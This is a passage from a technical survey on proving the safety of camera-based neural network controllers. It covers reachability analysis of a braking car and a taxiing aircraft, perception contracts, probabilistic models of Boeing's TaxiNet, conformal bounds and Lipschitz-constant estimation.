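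To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues combined the image generator, the controller and the law of motion into one function of the state, which keeps the relation between heading and steering. They first added the law of motion to the network as a final layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the result. This failed because the law contains the tangent of the steering angle, and the tool's first rough range for that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent becomes infinite. They then used star sets, which follow the ReLUs exactly, and replaced the curved functions in the law of motion with straight lines plus a margin for the error.

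To reduce multi-step error, they unroll the loop. They chain the functions for several steps into one large function and round to the grid only at the end. (The program also computes the set after each step in between, so that it does not miss a brief violation.)

Both changes reduced the number of cells marked as reachable. From one starting cell, the original method marked 55 cells after two steps, composition marked 40, and unrolling two steps marked 25. The team then repeated the earlier proof that the aircraft approaches the centre line. The final reachable set covered 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with two steps unrolled.

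All three methods completed that proof. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells to save time, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. Unrolling takes much more computing time because each additional step adds another copy of the networks and two more latent variables. On the original grid, the time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 hours for two.

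### A car that the analysis could not stop

In the braking benchmark, the car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and the controller issues 20 commands a second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second. Simulations found at least one crash in 3,463 of the cells. Analysis one step at a time could not prove any of the other 6,537 safe.

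The failure includes the easiest cell, in which the car is about 60 metres away and moving at less than 0.3 metres per second. In this benchmark, the car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared even when the network commands no braking. It would roll to a stop within about 2 centimetres whatever the network did, so a tighter bound on the network was not needed.

Rounding to the grid causes the failure. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car moving at 0.3 metres per second may slow only to 0.17. That speed is still in the lowest row of cells, so the analysis continues with the full row, which includes 0.3 again. The car also moves up to 1.5 centimetres. If it started at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell, and the analysis continues with all 60 centimetres of that cell. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

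Unrolling gives the car more time to slow down before the rounding. The analysis proved 384 cells safe with two steps unrolled and 2,669 with three. Unrolling more steps took too much computing time, so Cai and colleagues tried a slower controller, which makes each step longer.

| Commands per second | Crash found in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
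|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of proved cells depends almost entirely on the time between two roundings. At 0.05 seconds it is zero. At 0.1 seconds it is 384 for two fast steps and 390 for one slower step. At 0.2 seconds it is about 2,900 for either combination, and at 0.6 seconds it is 6,035. With five commands a second, the car slows by at least 0.5 metres per second in each step, which is more than the height of a cell, so the rounding can no longer undo the slowing.

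The slower controller is slightly worse at braking. In simulations, crashes occurred in 154 more cells at five commands a second than at 20. An engineer who slowed the controller to make the proof easier would accept these additional crashes in exchange for certainty about 3,366 more cells. A better analysis of the fast controller would remove the need for that choice.

### Working from both ends

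*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) settled every cell for the fast controller. It used the same greyscale image generator and controller as Cai and colleagues, so the gain comes entirely from the analysis.

Their program first simulates 5,000 random runs from each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any run crashes. For every other cell, it computes forward bounds step by step until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle. It does not snap these bounds to a fixed grid after each step. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds and cuts the cell into as many as 36 pieces, or still smaller pieces for three of the cells, and then tries unrolling.

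For the remaining cells, the program adds a backward analysis, which starts from the collision and over-approximates the set of states from which the car could still crash in the time left. If the forward set at some moment does not overlap the backward set for that moment, no run from the cell ends in a crash. The forward bounds then have to stay tight only up to that moment, and the backward bounds cover the time after it.

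| Analysis | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,464 unsafe |
| Forward bounds | 2,208 safe |
| Adjusted slopes and smaller pieces | 551 safe |
| Unrolling | 3 safe |
| Forward and backward bounds together | 3,774 safe |

The proofs cover 65 per cent of the grid. Under full braking, the car decelerates at about 7.9 metres per second squared. By the usual formula for stopping distance, even a perfect controller could stop in time from only about 68 per cent of the grid, so a crash is unavoidable from most of the unsafe cells. Some unsafe cells also contain safe states, because a cell counts as unsafe if even one run from it crashes.

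Unrolling settled only three cells here, although it was decisive for Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. One likely reason is that unrolling helped Cai and colleagues mainly by removing the error from rounding to the grid, which the forward analysis used by Akinwande and colleagues does not introduce.

The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), about 1,030 of them spent on the cells that the earlier study had left undecided. Computing time would rise steeply with more state variables. Dividing each of three variables into 100 parts would give a million cells, which would take one graphics processor about 12 years at the same average time per cell. The drone in the tool comparison has twelve state variables. Akinwande and colleagues do not guarantee that rounding errors in their bounding software cannot affect a result.

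### The colour version

Cai and colleagues had also built a version of the benchmark with colour images and attention layers, but reported results for it only at ten commands a second. Its image generator has 3.86 million parameters, and Akinwande and colleagues could not fit the verification problem into their graphics processor's memory. They therefore trained a much smaller camera surrogate, with 28,591 parameters, which they call a stochastic world model.

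Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees directly overhead. The distance to the obstacle and the car's speed enter at the start of the network, which computes the geometry of the scene. The sun's height enters near the end, where it can only rescale and shift whole grids of numbers, so it changes the scene's appearance but not its geometry. Geng and colleagues had dropped latent variables because nobody could say what range of conditions they stood for. Here the range has a clear meaning, and a proof covers every height of the sun within it.

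The training images came from 150 simulated drives, each with the sun in one position. In the proof, the sun's height can change at every step, so the analysis includes runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. The analysis is still sound, but including these runs makes the bounds looser than they need to be.

On images from drives not used in training, the new surrogate had a typical pixel error (root mean square) of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the older generator. The comparison may favour the new surrogate, because its training images came from the same collection as the test images, while the older generator's training images are unpublished. The new surrogate's error is still more than three times that of the best surrogate for the runway, which is a simpler scene.

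With the new surrogate and a convolutional perception network, the program decided more than 80 per cent of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, proving 4,677 safe and finding crashes in 3,498. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that analysing the complete grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also compared three perception networks on the same part of the grid, with about 10 GPU-hours for each:

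| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The convolutional network and the small attention network have about the same size and accuracy, so the difference between 120 and 55 cells probably comes from the attention layers, which are harder to bound tightly. Enlarging the attention network more than halved its error but reduced the number of proofs to less than a fifth. The network that is easiest to verify therefore estimates distance with more than twice the error of the most accurate one.

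### Proving a rule instead of a run

Another way to deal with accumulating errors is to avoid following runs. Suppose that full braking slows a car by 6 metres per second squared, so a car at speed v needs v²/12 metres to stop. Suppose also that the controller may give any command that leaves the car at least v²/12 metres from the obstacle at the end of the step. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 8.33 metres. If it is 9 metres from the obstacle, it may coast for a step of 0.05 seconds, because 8.5 metres remain. At 8.5 metres it may not coast for another step, but full braking will still stop it in time.

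A car that starts with enough room and obeys this rule always has enough room, so it never crashes. Such a rule is a control envelope. It permits many commands in most states and leaves the controller free to pursue comfort or fuel economy. An engineer proves once that every controller inside the envelope is safe, and then checks that the network never leaves it:

    if d ≥ v²/12, then the network's command for (d, v) obeys the rule

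This condition involves a single pass through the network. Every step starts from the same set of states, so errors do not accumulate from one step to the next, and the proof covers unlimited time.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer generalized this idea in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about programs that interact with continuous motion, so the proof of the envelope also covers the time between commands. Their method uses that proof to derive the condition the network must meet. Such conditions often contain terms like v², which most network verifiers cannot handle, so the software replaces these terms with straight-line bounds, runs an ordinary verifier, and checks any counterexample against the original condition.

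Researchers applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. A separate network, with 270 ReLUs, applies after each type of previous advice. The analysis leaves out the message that there is no conflict. Earlier research had supplied a proven envelope. For an approaching aircraft in level flight, the networks that apply after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe for unlimited time, in about 20 minutes each. The other six networks were unsafe. In one case, a network changed its advice from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

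The approach needs a known envelope, and it is even harder to apply when the controller uses a camera. The condition for the braking car relates a command to the distance d and speed v. A network that receives those two numbers can be checked against the condition directly, but an image-based controller receives pixels, and the condition does not specify which images correspond to a distance of 9 metres.

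A camera surrogate would supply that connection and reduce the inputs to the state and a few latent variables. The surrogate and the controller would then form one network with thousands of ReLUs, but the largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified had 270. In the worst case, their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs, so applying it directly to the pixels is infeasible.

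## Can an error bound stand in for the network?

When a controller has a separate perception network, the only fact a safety proof needs about the camera and network is a bound on how far their estimates can be from the true state. The proof can then leave out the pixels, filters and ReLUs. This makes it no harder for a network with a billion parameters than for one with 750, but someone still has to show that the bound holds.

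### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a relation M between the true state s and the estimate ŝ. In their survey, Mitra and colleagues split the safety argument into two conditions:

    conformance:  every estimate that the camera and network produce obeys M
    correctness:  if every estimate obeys M, the loop is safe

Correctness does not involve the network, so engineers can prove it with control theory methods that long predate the widespread use of neural networks. The usual network verifiers cannot prove conformance, because they relate the network's output to the pixels of its input image, whereas a contract relates the output to the system's true state when the image was taken.

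Take the plant from the previous section, in which the next x is x + u, and let the controller compute u = -0.5x̂ from an estimate x̂. Suppose the contract limits the error e = x̂ - x to at most 0.5 + 0.2|x|. Then

    next x = x - 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x - 0.5e
    |next x| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.5 + 0.2|x|) = 0.6|x| + 0.25

If |x| starts at 2, its upper limits over the next three steps are 1.45, 1.12 and 0.92. Each limit is 0.6 times the previous one plus 0.25, so the limits approach 0.625. If |x| starts at or below 0.625, it never exceeds 0.625. Even if the estimate is wrong at every step, the errors do not build up, because each step shrinks the effect of earlier ones. The proof holds for unlimited time and for every network that satisfies the contract.

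How fast the error grows with distance matters more here than its size at the centre. If the contract allowed errors of 0.5 + |x|, the network could estimate -0.5 when x is 2. The controller would then move the plant to 2.25, and similar estimates could push it outwards without end.

A much looser contract is enough if the only requirement is that |x| never exceeds 2. The next x must then lie between -2 and 2, which gives

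    x - 4 ≤ e ≤ x + 4

At x = 2, the network may overestimate x by as much as 6 but underestimate it by only 2. An overestimate makes the controller correct too strongly, but the plant has plenty of room on the other side. A large underestimate pushes the plant over the nearby limit. A single bound for all states and both directions would have to be |e| ≤ 2. Mitra and colleagues report that such uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary, so most contracts allow different errors in different states.

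### Contracts for lane keeping

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built such contracts for a simulated electric car. The car uses LaneNet, a CNN that marks the pixels belonging to lane markings. Other software converts these pixels into the car's heading and its distance from the middle of the lane, and a standard steering law uses these two values to steer. The car counts as unsafe when it is more than 2 metres from the middle of the lane.

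The researchers considered positions within 1.2 metres of the middle and headings within 15 degrees, and divided them into cells. For each cell they collected at least 300 images, in daylight and at dawn, on roads with two, four and six lanes. The contract for a cell has the form

    ‖estimate - (A × true value + b)‖ ≤ r

Linear regression on the images gives A and b, which describe the network's systematic bias in that cell, such as a tendency to place the car too far left. The radius r comes from the safety requirement. An optimization program finds the nearest estimate that would make the car violate the requirement, and r is set slightly below the distance to that estimate. The contract is therefore correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this by running CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, on code for the steering law and the car's motion. They still had to measure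 how often the network's estimates fell inside the circle.

With the finest division, into 160 cells, the figure exceeded 90 per cent in several cells but was close to zero in a diagonal band that included the middle of the lane, where the car was exactly on course. The band appeared because the researchers chose to require, for their proof, that a measure of tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In the example above, this means |next x| ≤ |x|. For positive x, that permits errors between -x and 3x, but when the car is exactly on course, at x = 0, it permits no error at all, even a harmless one. When Hsieh and colleagues tried two other measures of tracking error, the cells with low conformance moved to wherever the new measure was zero.

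Conformance improved with smaller cells and when testing was limited to two-lane roads. A second study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of maize and tobacco, showed the same pattern. But a proof needs every estimate to obey the contract, and at 90 per cent conformance, the estimate for one image in ten does not. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled positions and road types evenly, which does not match how often a car encounters them on a real road.

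### Counting the network's mistakes

An analyst can also accept that large errors happen and estimate how often. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. The controller in their model distinguishes only five ranges of position and three of heading. Using 11,108 images with known positions, they counted how often each true range led to each estimate. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it is:

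| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability. When the aircraft points right, the network's estimate is "right" for 51.6 per cent of images and "left" for 10.7 per cent. The researchers then replaced the camera and the network with a random draw from these probabilities. Combining this draw with simple models of the controller and the aircraft gives a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and on chance. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability that the chain ever reaches a given state. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

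The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The study plots the failure probabilities without listing them, so the figures here are calculated from the published model. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has about a 0.9 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway within three control steps and an 8 per cent chance within ten. Its chance of turning too far is about 1.7 per cent within three steps and 10 per cent within ten. These figures are alarming for an aircraft, but the network was experimental and the model is coarse, since one wrong turn shifts the aircraft by a whole range of positions. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact values, and began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

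The extended version of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* includes the counts for position, which show that the network is least accurate where accuracy matters most. It classified 84 per cent of the images taken near the centre line correctly. When the aircraft was more than 4.8 metres to the left, the network classified only 25 per cent of the images correctly and placed the aircraft near the centre line in 38 per cent.

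The probabilities come from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the results. This was much slower, and within two hours they could cover only the first three steps. The plotted intervals for those steps reach no higher than about 4 per cent for leaving the taxiway and 6 per cent for turning too far. The calculation left out every mistake that had not occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed an aircraft on the right of the taxiway when it was at the far left, but only 398 images showed that position. If these images are independent, the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as 0.75 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and the mistake would make the controller steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

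The researchers then added a run-time guard based on rules they had extracted from the network's internal values. These rules tend to apply when an estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of them, the system rejects it and takes another, and after a set number of rejections in a row it hands control to the pilot. About 82 per cent of the images passed. The network estimated the heading correctly in 76 per cent of these, compared with 70 per cent of all images. In the model, the guard roughly halves both failure probabilities over three steps, to about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent.

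The probability of handing over to the pilot is also very low in the model, because each new image has an independent 82 per cent chance of passing. But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes representative, independent images and conditions that do not change over time, and they describe it as an average-case analysis, not a worst-case one.

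### The least that any network must do

A probabilistic model describes one network on one collection of images. The follow-up study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), derives safety requirements without using the network or the images. It models only the controller and the aircraft and lets the network's estimates take any value. A program then works backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates must not occur in each situation.

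The result is the weakest assumption under which the modelled aircraft is safe, so any network that can violate it can cause a failure. In the example with x, the range x - 4 ≤ e ≤ x + 4 is the weakest assumption that keeps |x| at or below 2.

One requirement for TaxiNet applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees further right. The requirement allows the network to wrongly estimate either that the aircraft is near the centre line or that it points straight ahead, because the controller turns left in either case. If the network makes both mistakes, the controller steers straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The requirement is a more useful training target than overall accuracy because it separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. Boeing used such requirements to help specify what the network must do.

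The assumptions are small. With three ranges of position, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption for every image. They suggest using the assumption for testing and training, or to monitor the estimates while the aircraft is moving. A monitor has no access to the true position, so they derived a second, stricter version that refers only to the estimates. This version works because the estimates determine the commands, and the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and moves exactly as commanded, so the estimates also determine where it is. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would weaken that link.

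They also calculated the probability that TaxiNet would violate the stricter version at least once during a run. This probability approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

### A bound from sixty runs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of errors into a bound with a stated probability. Suppose we have measured k errors and want a bound that the next error exceeds with a probability of at most α. We sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

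    r = (k + 1)(1 - α), rounded up

With 60 measured errors and α = 0.05, (60 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 57.95, which rounds up to 58, so the bound is the 58th-smallest error, or the third-largest. If the measured errors and a new one all come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 61. The chance that it is among the 58 smallest, and so within the bound, is 58/61, or 95.1 per cent.

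The rule requires no knowledge of the network and no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But it gives a finite bound only with at least 1/α - 1 measurements, where α is the failure probability. That means 19 measurements for a failure probability of 5 per cent and 999,999 for one in a million.

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to end-to-end controllers, which produce no state estimate to compare with the truth. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a convolutional controller. These networks take the true state as input instead of an image, so existing tools can compute their reachable sets. Training also reduced the networks' Lipschitz constants to keep those sets tight. The researchers then measured how far the imitation deviated from the original and widened the reachable sets by a conformal bound on the deviation. This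 requires no camera surrogate, but someone has to run the original system and record its true states.

They compared two ways of measuring the deviation. One is the largest distance between the two systems' states during a run, which they add to the finished reachable sets. The other is the largest difference between the two controllers' commands, which they add to the range of commands at every step. They divided the starting states into regions and calculated the bounds from 60 runs per region, with α = 0.05. For the comparison, they split the starting states into smaller cells and counted a cell as truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The table gives the results with several imitating networks per system.

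| System | Safe cells verified, bound on states | Safe cells verified, bound on commands | Verified cells that were truly safe, bound on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79% | 41% | 99.85% |
| Mountain Car | 72% | 27% | 97.9% |
| Cart and pole | 75% | 72% | 100% |

The analysis verified fewer cells with the bound on commands, probably because it has to allow for the largest difference at every step, and feedback then widens the sets, as the previous section describes. A bound on whole runs already includes the effect of feedback.

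In Mountain Car, about 2 per cent of the cells verified with the bound on states contained a failing run. The researchers had allowed up to 5 per cent, but a sound method would not have verified any of those cells. The study's theorem is also worded more strongly than the quantile rule justifies, because it refers to the whole reachable set from a region, whereas the rule covers one new run from a randomly chosen start. A region can satisfy the rule and still contain a small group of starting states from which the controller always fails. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on independent samples from a fixed distribution gives a weaker guarantee than exhaustive verification.

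### The worst error at every moment

If there is a fixed bound on the error of the estimates, an analysis can assume that the error always takes the most harmful value within it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute a value V for every state and time, which is the smallest safety margin the plant will have from then on if the errors are as harmful as possible. In steps of time Δt, the calculation is

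    V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over e of V(next state, t + Δt)

Here l(x) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the runway's edge, and e ranges over all permitted errors. At the final time V equals l, and a program computes V backwards in time from there over a grid of states. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time form of this rule. A state is safe if V is positive.

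Lin and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aircraft with the steering law from the first section. That law is simple enough that the most harmful error always lies at one end of its range, so the program does not have to search for it. They took the error bounds from a test set of simulated runway images. With bounds wide enough to include 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, an aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With bounds that include 99.7 per cent, the proof fails, because some sequence of permitted errors takes the aircraft off the runway. (A different choice of steering coefficients passed at that level.)

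Coverage of 99.68 per cent leaves out about one image in 300. If the controller uses one image a second and the errors are independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs contain at least one error that the proof does not cover. Most of those runs would probably end safely, since the analysis assumes a far more harmful sequence of errors than usually occurs. But raising the coverage only from 99.68 to 99.7 per cent changed the result, so the result depends on the rarest errors in the test set, for which there is the least data.

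Random simulation is a poor substitute for worst-case analysis. In a second example, a rover has to avoid obstacles in the dark, and its errors grow until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on their grid. They still missed many states from which a collision was possible, because random errors seldom all push the rover in the same direction.

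The method also gave tighter results than NNV 2.0, a tool that carries star sets forward step by step. On a simpler version of the rover task, NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The new method's weakness is its grid, because the number of points multiplies with every state variable, as in the braking study. At 100 points per variable, the twelve-variable drone would need 10²⁴ points.

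### From the sample to the real world

In all these methods, the evidence about the camera and network comes from a sample of images or runs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), which uses contracts to correct estimates at runtime, explains that perception depends on the surroundings in such complicated ways that researchers can check conformance only on data. Even if a contract is proved correct, the safety of the whole loop is therefore no more certain than the evidence for conformance.

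More images reduce the statistical uncertainty only for the conditions in which the engineers took them. If 1 per cent of images break a contract and these are scattered at random, the aircraft usually recovers before the next bad estimate. But if they all come from evenings with a low sun ahead, the contract may fail at every step of an evening run. Similarly, when the aircraft is at the left of the taxiway, TaxiNet has a 38 per cent chance of placing it near the centre line from a single image. The chance of this happening three times in a row would be about 6 per cent if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 38 per cent if the same shadow or glare caused all three.

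The loop can also take the plant to states that are rare in the data. In the TaxiNet collection, 4,084 images show the aircraft near the centre line and 1,027 show it more than 4.8 metres away on either side. An error moves the aircraft outwards, where there are fewer images and the network is less accurate, which makes another error more likely. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this imbalance by collecting images for every cell, whether or not the car would normally go there.

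A contract partly helps with this problem. In the example, the correctness proof shows that x stays between -2 and 2 unless an estimate breaks the contract first, so engineers need to check conformance only for states in that range. If they retrain the network, the proof remains valid, but they have to check conformance again.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that neither perception contracts nor the earlier probabilistic models provide guarantees in new surroundings, where the images differ in character from those used to build the model. They propose a guarantee in two layers. The first is a probabilistic model in which each probability is a range instead of a single number, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of a safe run that these ranges allow. For the second, engineers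 collect runs in the new surroundings and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there lie within the ranges. The result has the form "with 95 per cent confidence that the model applies here, at least 99 per cent of runs are safe". In tests on Mountain Car and an artificial example, this confidence reliably separated familiar surroundings from changed ones. The method still needs recorded runs with known true states from every new place.

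Supporters of contracts also use failures of conformance to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They start with a wide set of conditions and look for a contract that satisfies both requirements. If there is none, they remove some conditions and try again, always keeping at least one in which the system is known to work. The remaining conditions are a candidate for the system's operational design domain. According to Mitra and colleagues, *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) used this procedure for an aircraft that lands by camera and found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which landing is safe.

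This turns a vague worry about lighting into limits that a pilot or operator can check before a flight. But the limits cover only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. A domain defined by light and sun angle does not exclude a wet runway, and if the data contain only dry runways, the contract provides no evidence about landing on a wet one.

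## What can stability theory prove about such loops?

Control engineers could prove feedback loops stable long before neural networks were used in them. Many of their methods describe a hard-to-analyze component with a few inequalities instead of tracking its behavior step by step, so the guarantees hold indefinitely. The simplest inequality limits how much the component's output can change when its input changes. Calculating this limit for a network that processes images takes a lot of computation, and the limit alone proves little about a loop with a camera.

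### Gain around a loop

The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. For a network, the corresponding number is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

    ‖f(x) - f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x - y‖   for all inputs x and y

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If L = 2, a change of size 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.2. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network controller's Lipschitz constant limits its gain, so a tight estimate can help prove the loop stable.

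The proof uses the small-gain theorem, by which a loop of two components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Suppose that everything except the network has a gain of 0.5. Any network with a constant below 2 is then safe to connect. If the constant is 1.5, a disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most 0.75 after one trip round the loop and at most 0.56 after two. The original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + ... = 4. If the constant is 3, the product is 1.5 and the theorem does not apply. The loop may still be stable, because the gains don't measure whether the network pushes the plant towards its target or away from it.

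The theorem also requires the rest of the loop to have a finite gain. The taxiing aircraft does not have one, because with its wheels straight, a tiny heading error carries it further and further from the centre line. Engineers can avoid this problem by first closing the loop with an ideal steering law, then treating only the network's deviation from that law as the uncertain component.

### Estimating the constant

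Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so engineers use upper bounds. The fastest method multiplies the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the most its weights can magnify any input. ReLUs add no factor because they never magnify a change. Three layers of norm 3 give a bound of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. In the loop above, the product of gains is then 13.5, which is too large to prove stability, even if the network's true constant is 1.5 and the loop is stable. The bound is loose because it assumes that each layer passes on the kind of change that the next layer magnifies most.

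The network with two ReLUs from the section on output bounds, y = ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x), shows how to do better. Both of its layers have norm √2, so the product is 2, but y never changes faster than x and the true constant is 1. To prove this, let x change by Δ, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the two ReLUs' outputs. A ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and Δ. Therefore a(Δ - a) cannot be negative, and neither can b(Δ - b). The output changes by a - b, and multiplying out confirms that

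    Δ² - (a - b)² = 2a(Δ - a) + 2b(Δ - b) + (Δ - a - b)²

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the change in y is never larger than the change in x.

LipSDP, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, automates the search for such identities. It assigns a multiplier to each ReLU's inequality (both are 2 here) and finds the smallest L that leaves a sum of squares. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software can solve these problems to their global optimum.

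The method comes in several versions, from one multiplier per layer to one for every pair of neurons. The pairwise version gave bounds close to a simple lower limit on the true constant. However, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites counterexamples to this version, so its bounds are not guaranteed. The version with one multiplier per neuron, as in the example, avoids these counterexamples.

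LipSDP's matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. For the braking network, with 1,024 pixels and about 8,400 ReLUs, that would be roughly 9,400 rows and 44 million distinct entries. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the condition on this matrix into an equivalent set of conditions on smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. ECLipsE, a later method, works through the network one layer at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses such bounds to analyse feedback loops, reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. These methods help with deep networks, but a single layer that processes a large image still has a very large matrix.

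### Convolution as a system in two dimensions

Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, found that LipSDP's computing time for a single convolutional layer grew roughly with the eleventh power of the image's width. At that rate, doubling the width would multiply the time by about 2,000. LipSDP treats the convolution as a dense layer and doesn't exploit the repetition of the same few weights at every position.

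Their own method treats the filter as a dynamical system. An ordinary dynamical system moves through time and carries a small memory from one moment to the next. A filter moves across the image in two directions and needs to store only a few pixels it has just passed. The rule for updating this memory is the same at every position.

The proof uses a bound on change that resembles an energy balance in physics. At each position, the change that leaves plus the change that enters memory must not exceed the change already in memory plus a fixed multiple of the incoming change. If the update rule satisfies one matrix condition, this bound holds at every position, and therefore for images of any size.

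The researchers tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers, with 9 by 9 and 5 by 5 filters, followed by dense layers of 50 and 10 neurons.

| Image | Method | Time | Upper bound on the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | Product of layers | 0.01 s | 43.0 |
| 14 × 14 | 2-D system | 83 s | 23.9 |
| 14 × 14 | LipSDP | 334 s | 12.0 |
| 28 × 28 | Product of layers | 0.6 s | 47.3 |
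| 28 × 28 | 2-D system | 1,550 s | 18.9 |
| 28 × 28 | LipSDP | out of memory | none |

On the small images, the new method was four times as fast as LipSDP, but its bound was twice as high. On the larger images, where the network has 5,434 neurons, it was the only method to improve on the simple product. Its running time still rose almost twentyfold, probably because the first dense layer grows with the image.

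Pauli, Allgöwer and Gramlich (2024) also present semidefinite programs that give significantly lower bounds than the commonly used spectral ones, which rely on the norms of the layers, but require more computation. A small-gain proof has to use the bound, even if the true constant is much smaller. If a controller had the bound of 18.9 from the table, the rest of the loop would need a gain below about 0.05.

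Engineers can also build the limit into the network. The crude way is to scale down its output. Dividing the output by 13.5 lowers the bound from 27 to 2, but if the true constant was 1.5, it falls to about 0.11, and the network may respond too weakly to control anything. *LipKernel* (2024) instead constructs convolutional layers that satisfy a prescribed bound for any values of their parameters, so training can improve the network without exceeding the limit.

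### What the camera adds

Even an exact Lipschitz constant bounds only how much the network's output can change when the pixels change. The loop also contains the camera, and a small change in the system's state can cause a large change in the pixels.

Suppose an image has 100 rows and shows the centre line as a vertical stripe one pixel wide, with a brightness of 0.9 on tarmac of 0.4. Each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground. When the aircraft moves 10 centimetres sideways, two pixels in every row change by 0.5, so the image changes by 0.5 × √200 = 7.1. The camera's gain is therefore at least 71 per metre. But when the aircraft moves 5 metres sideways, the image also changes by 7.1, because the stripe again moves to a different column.

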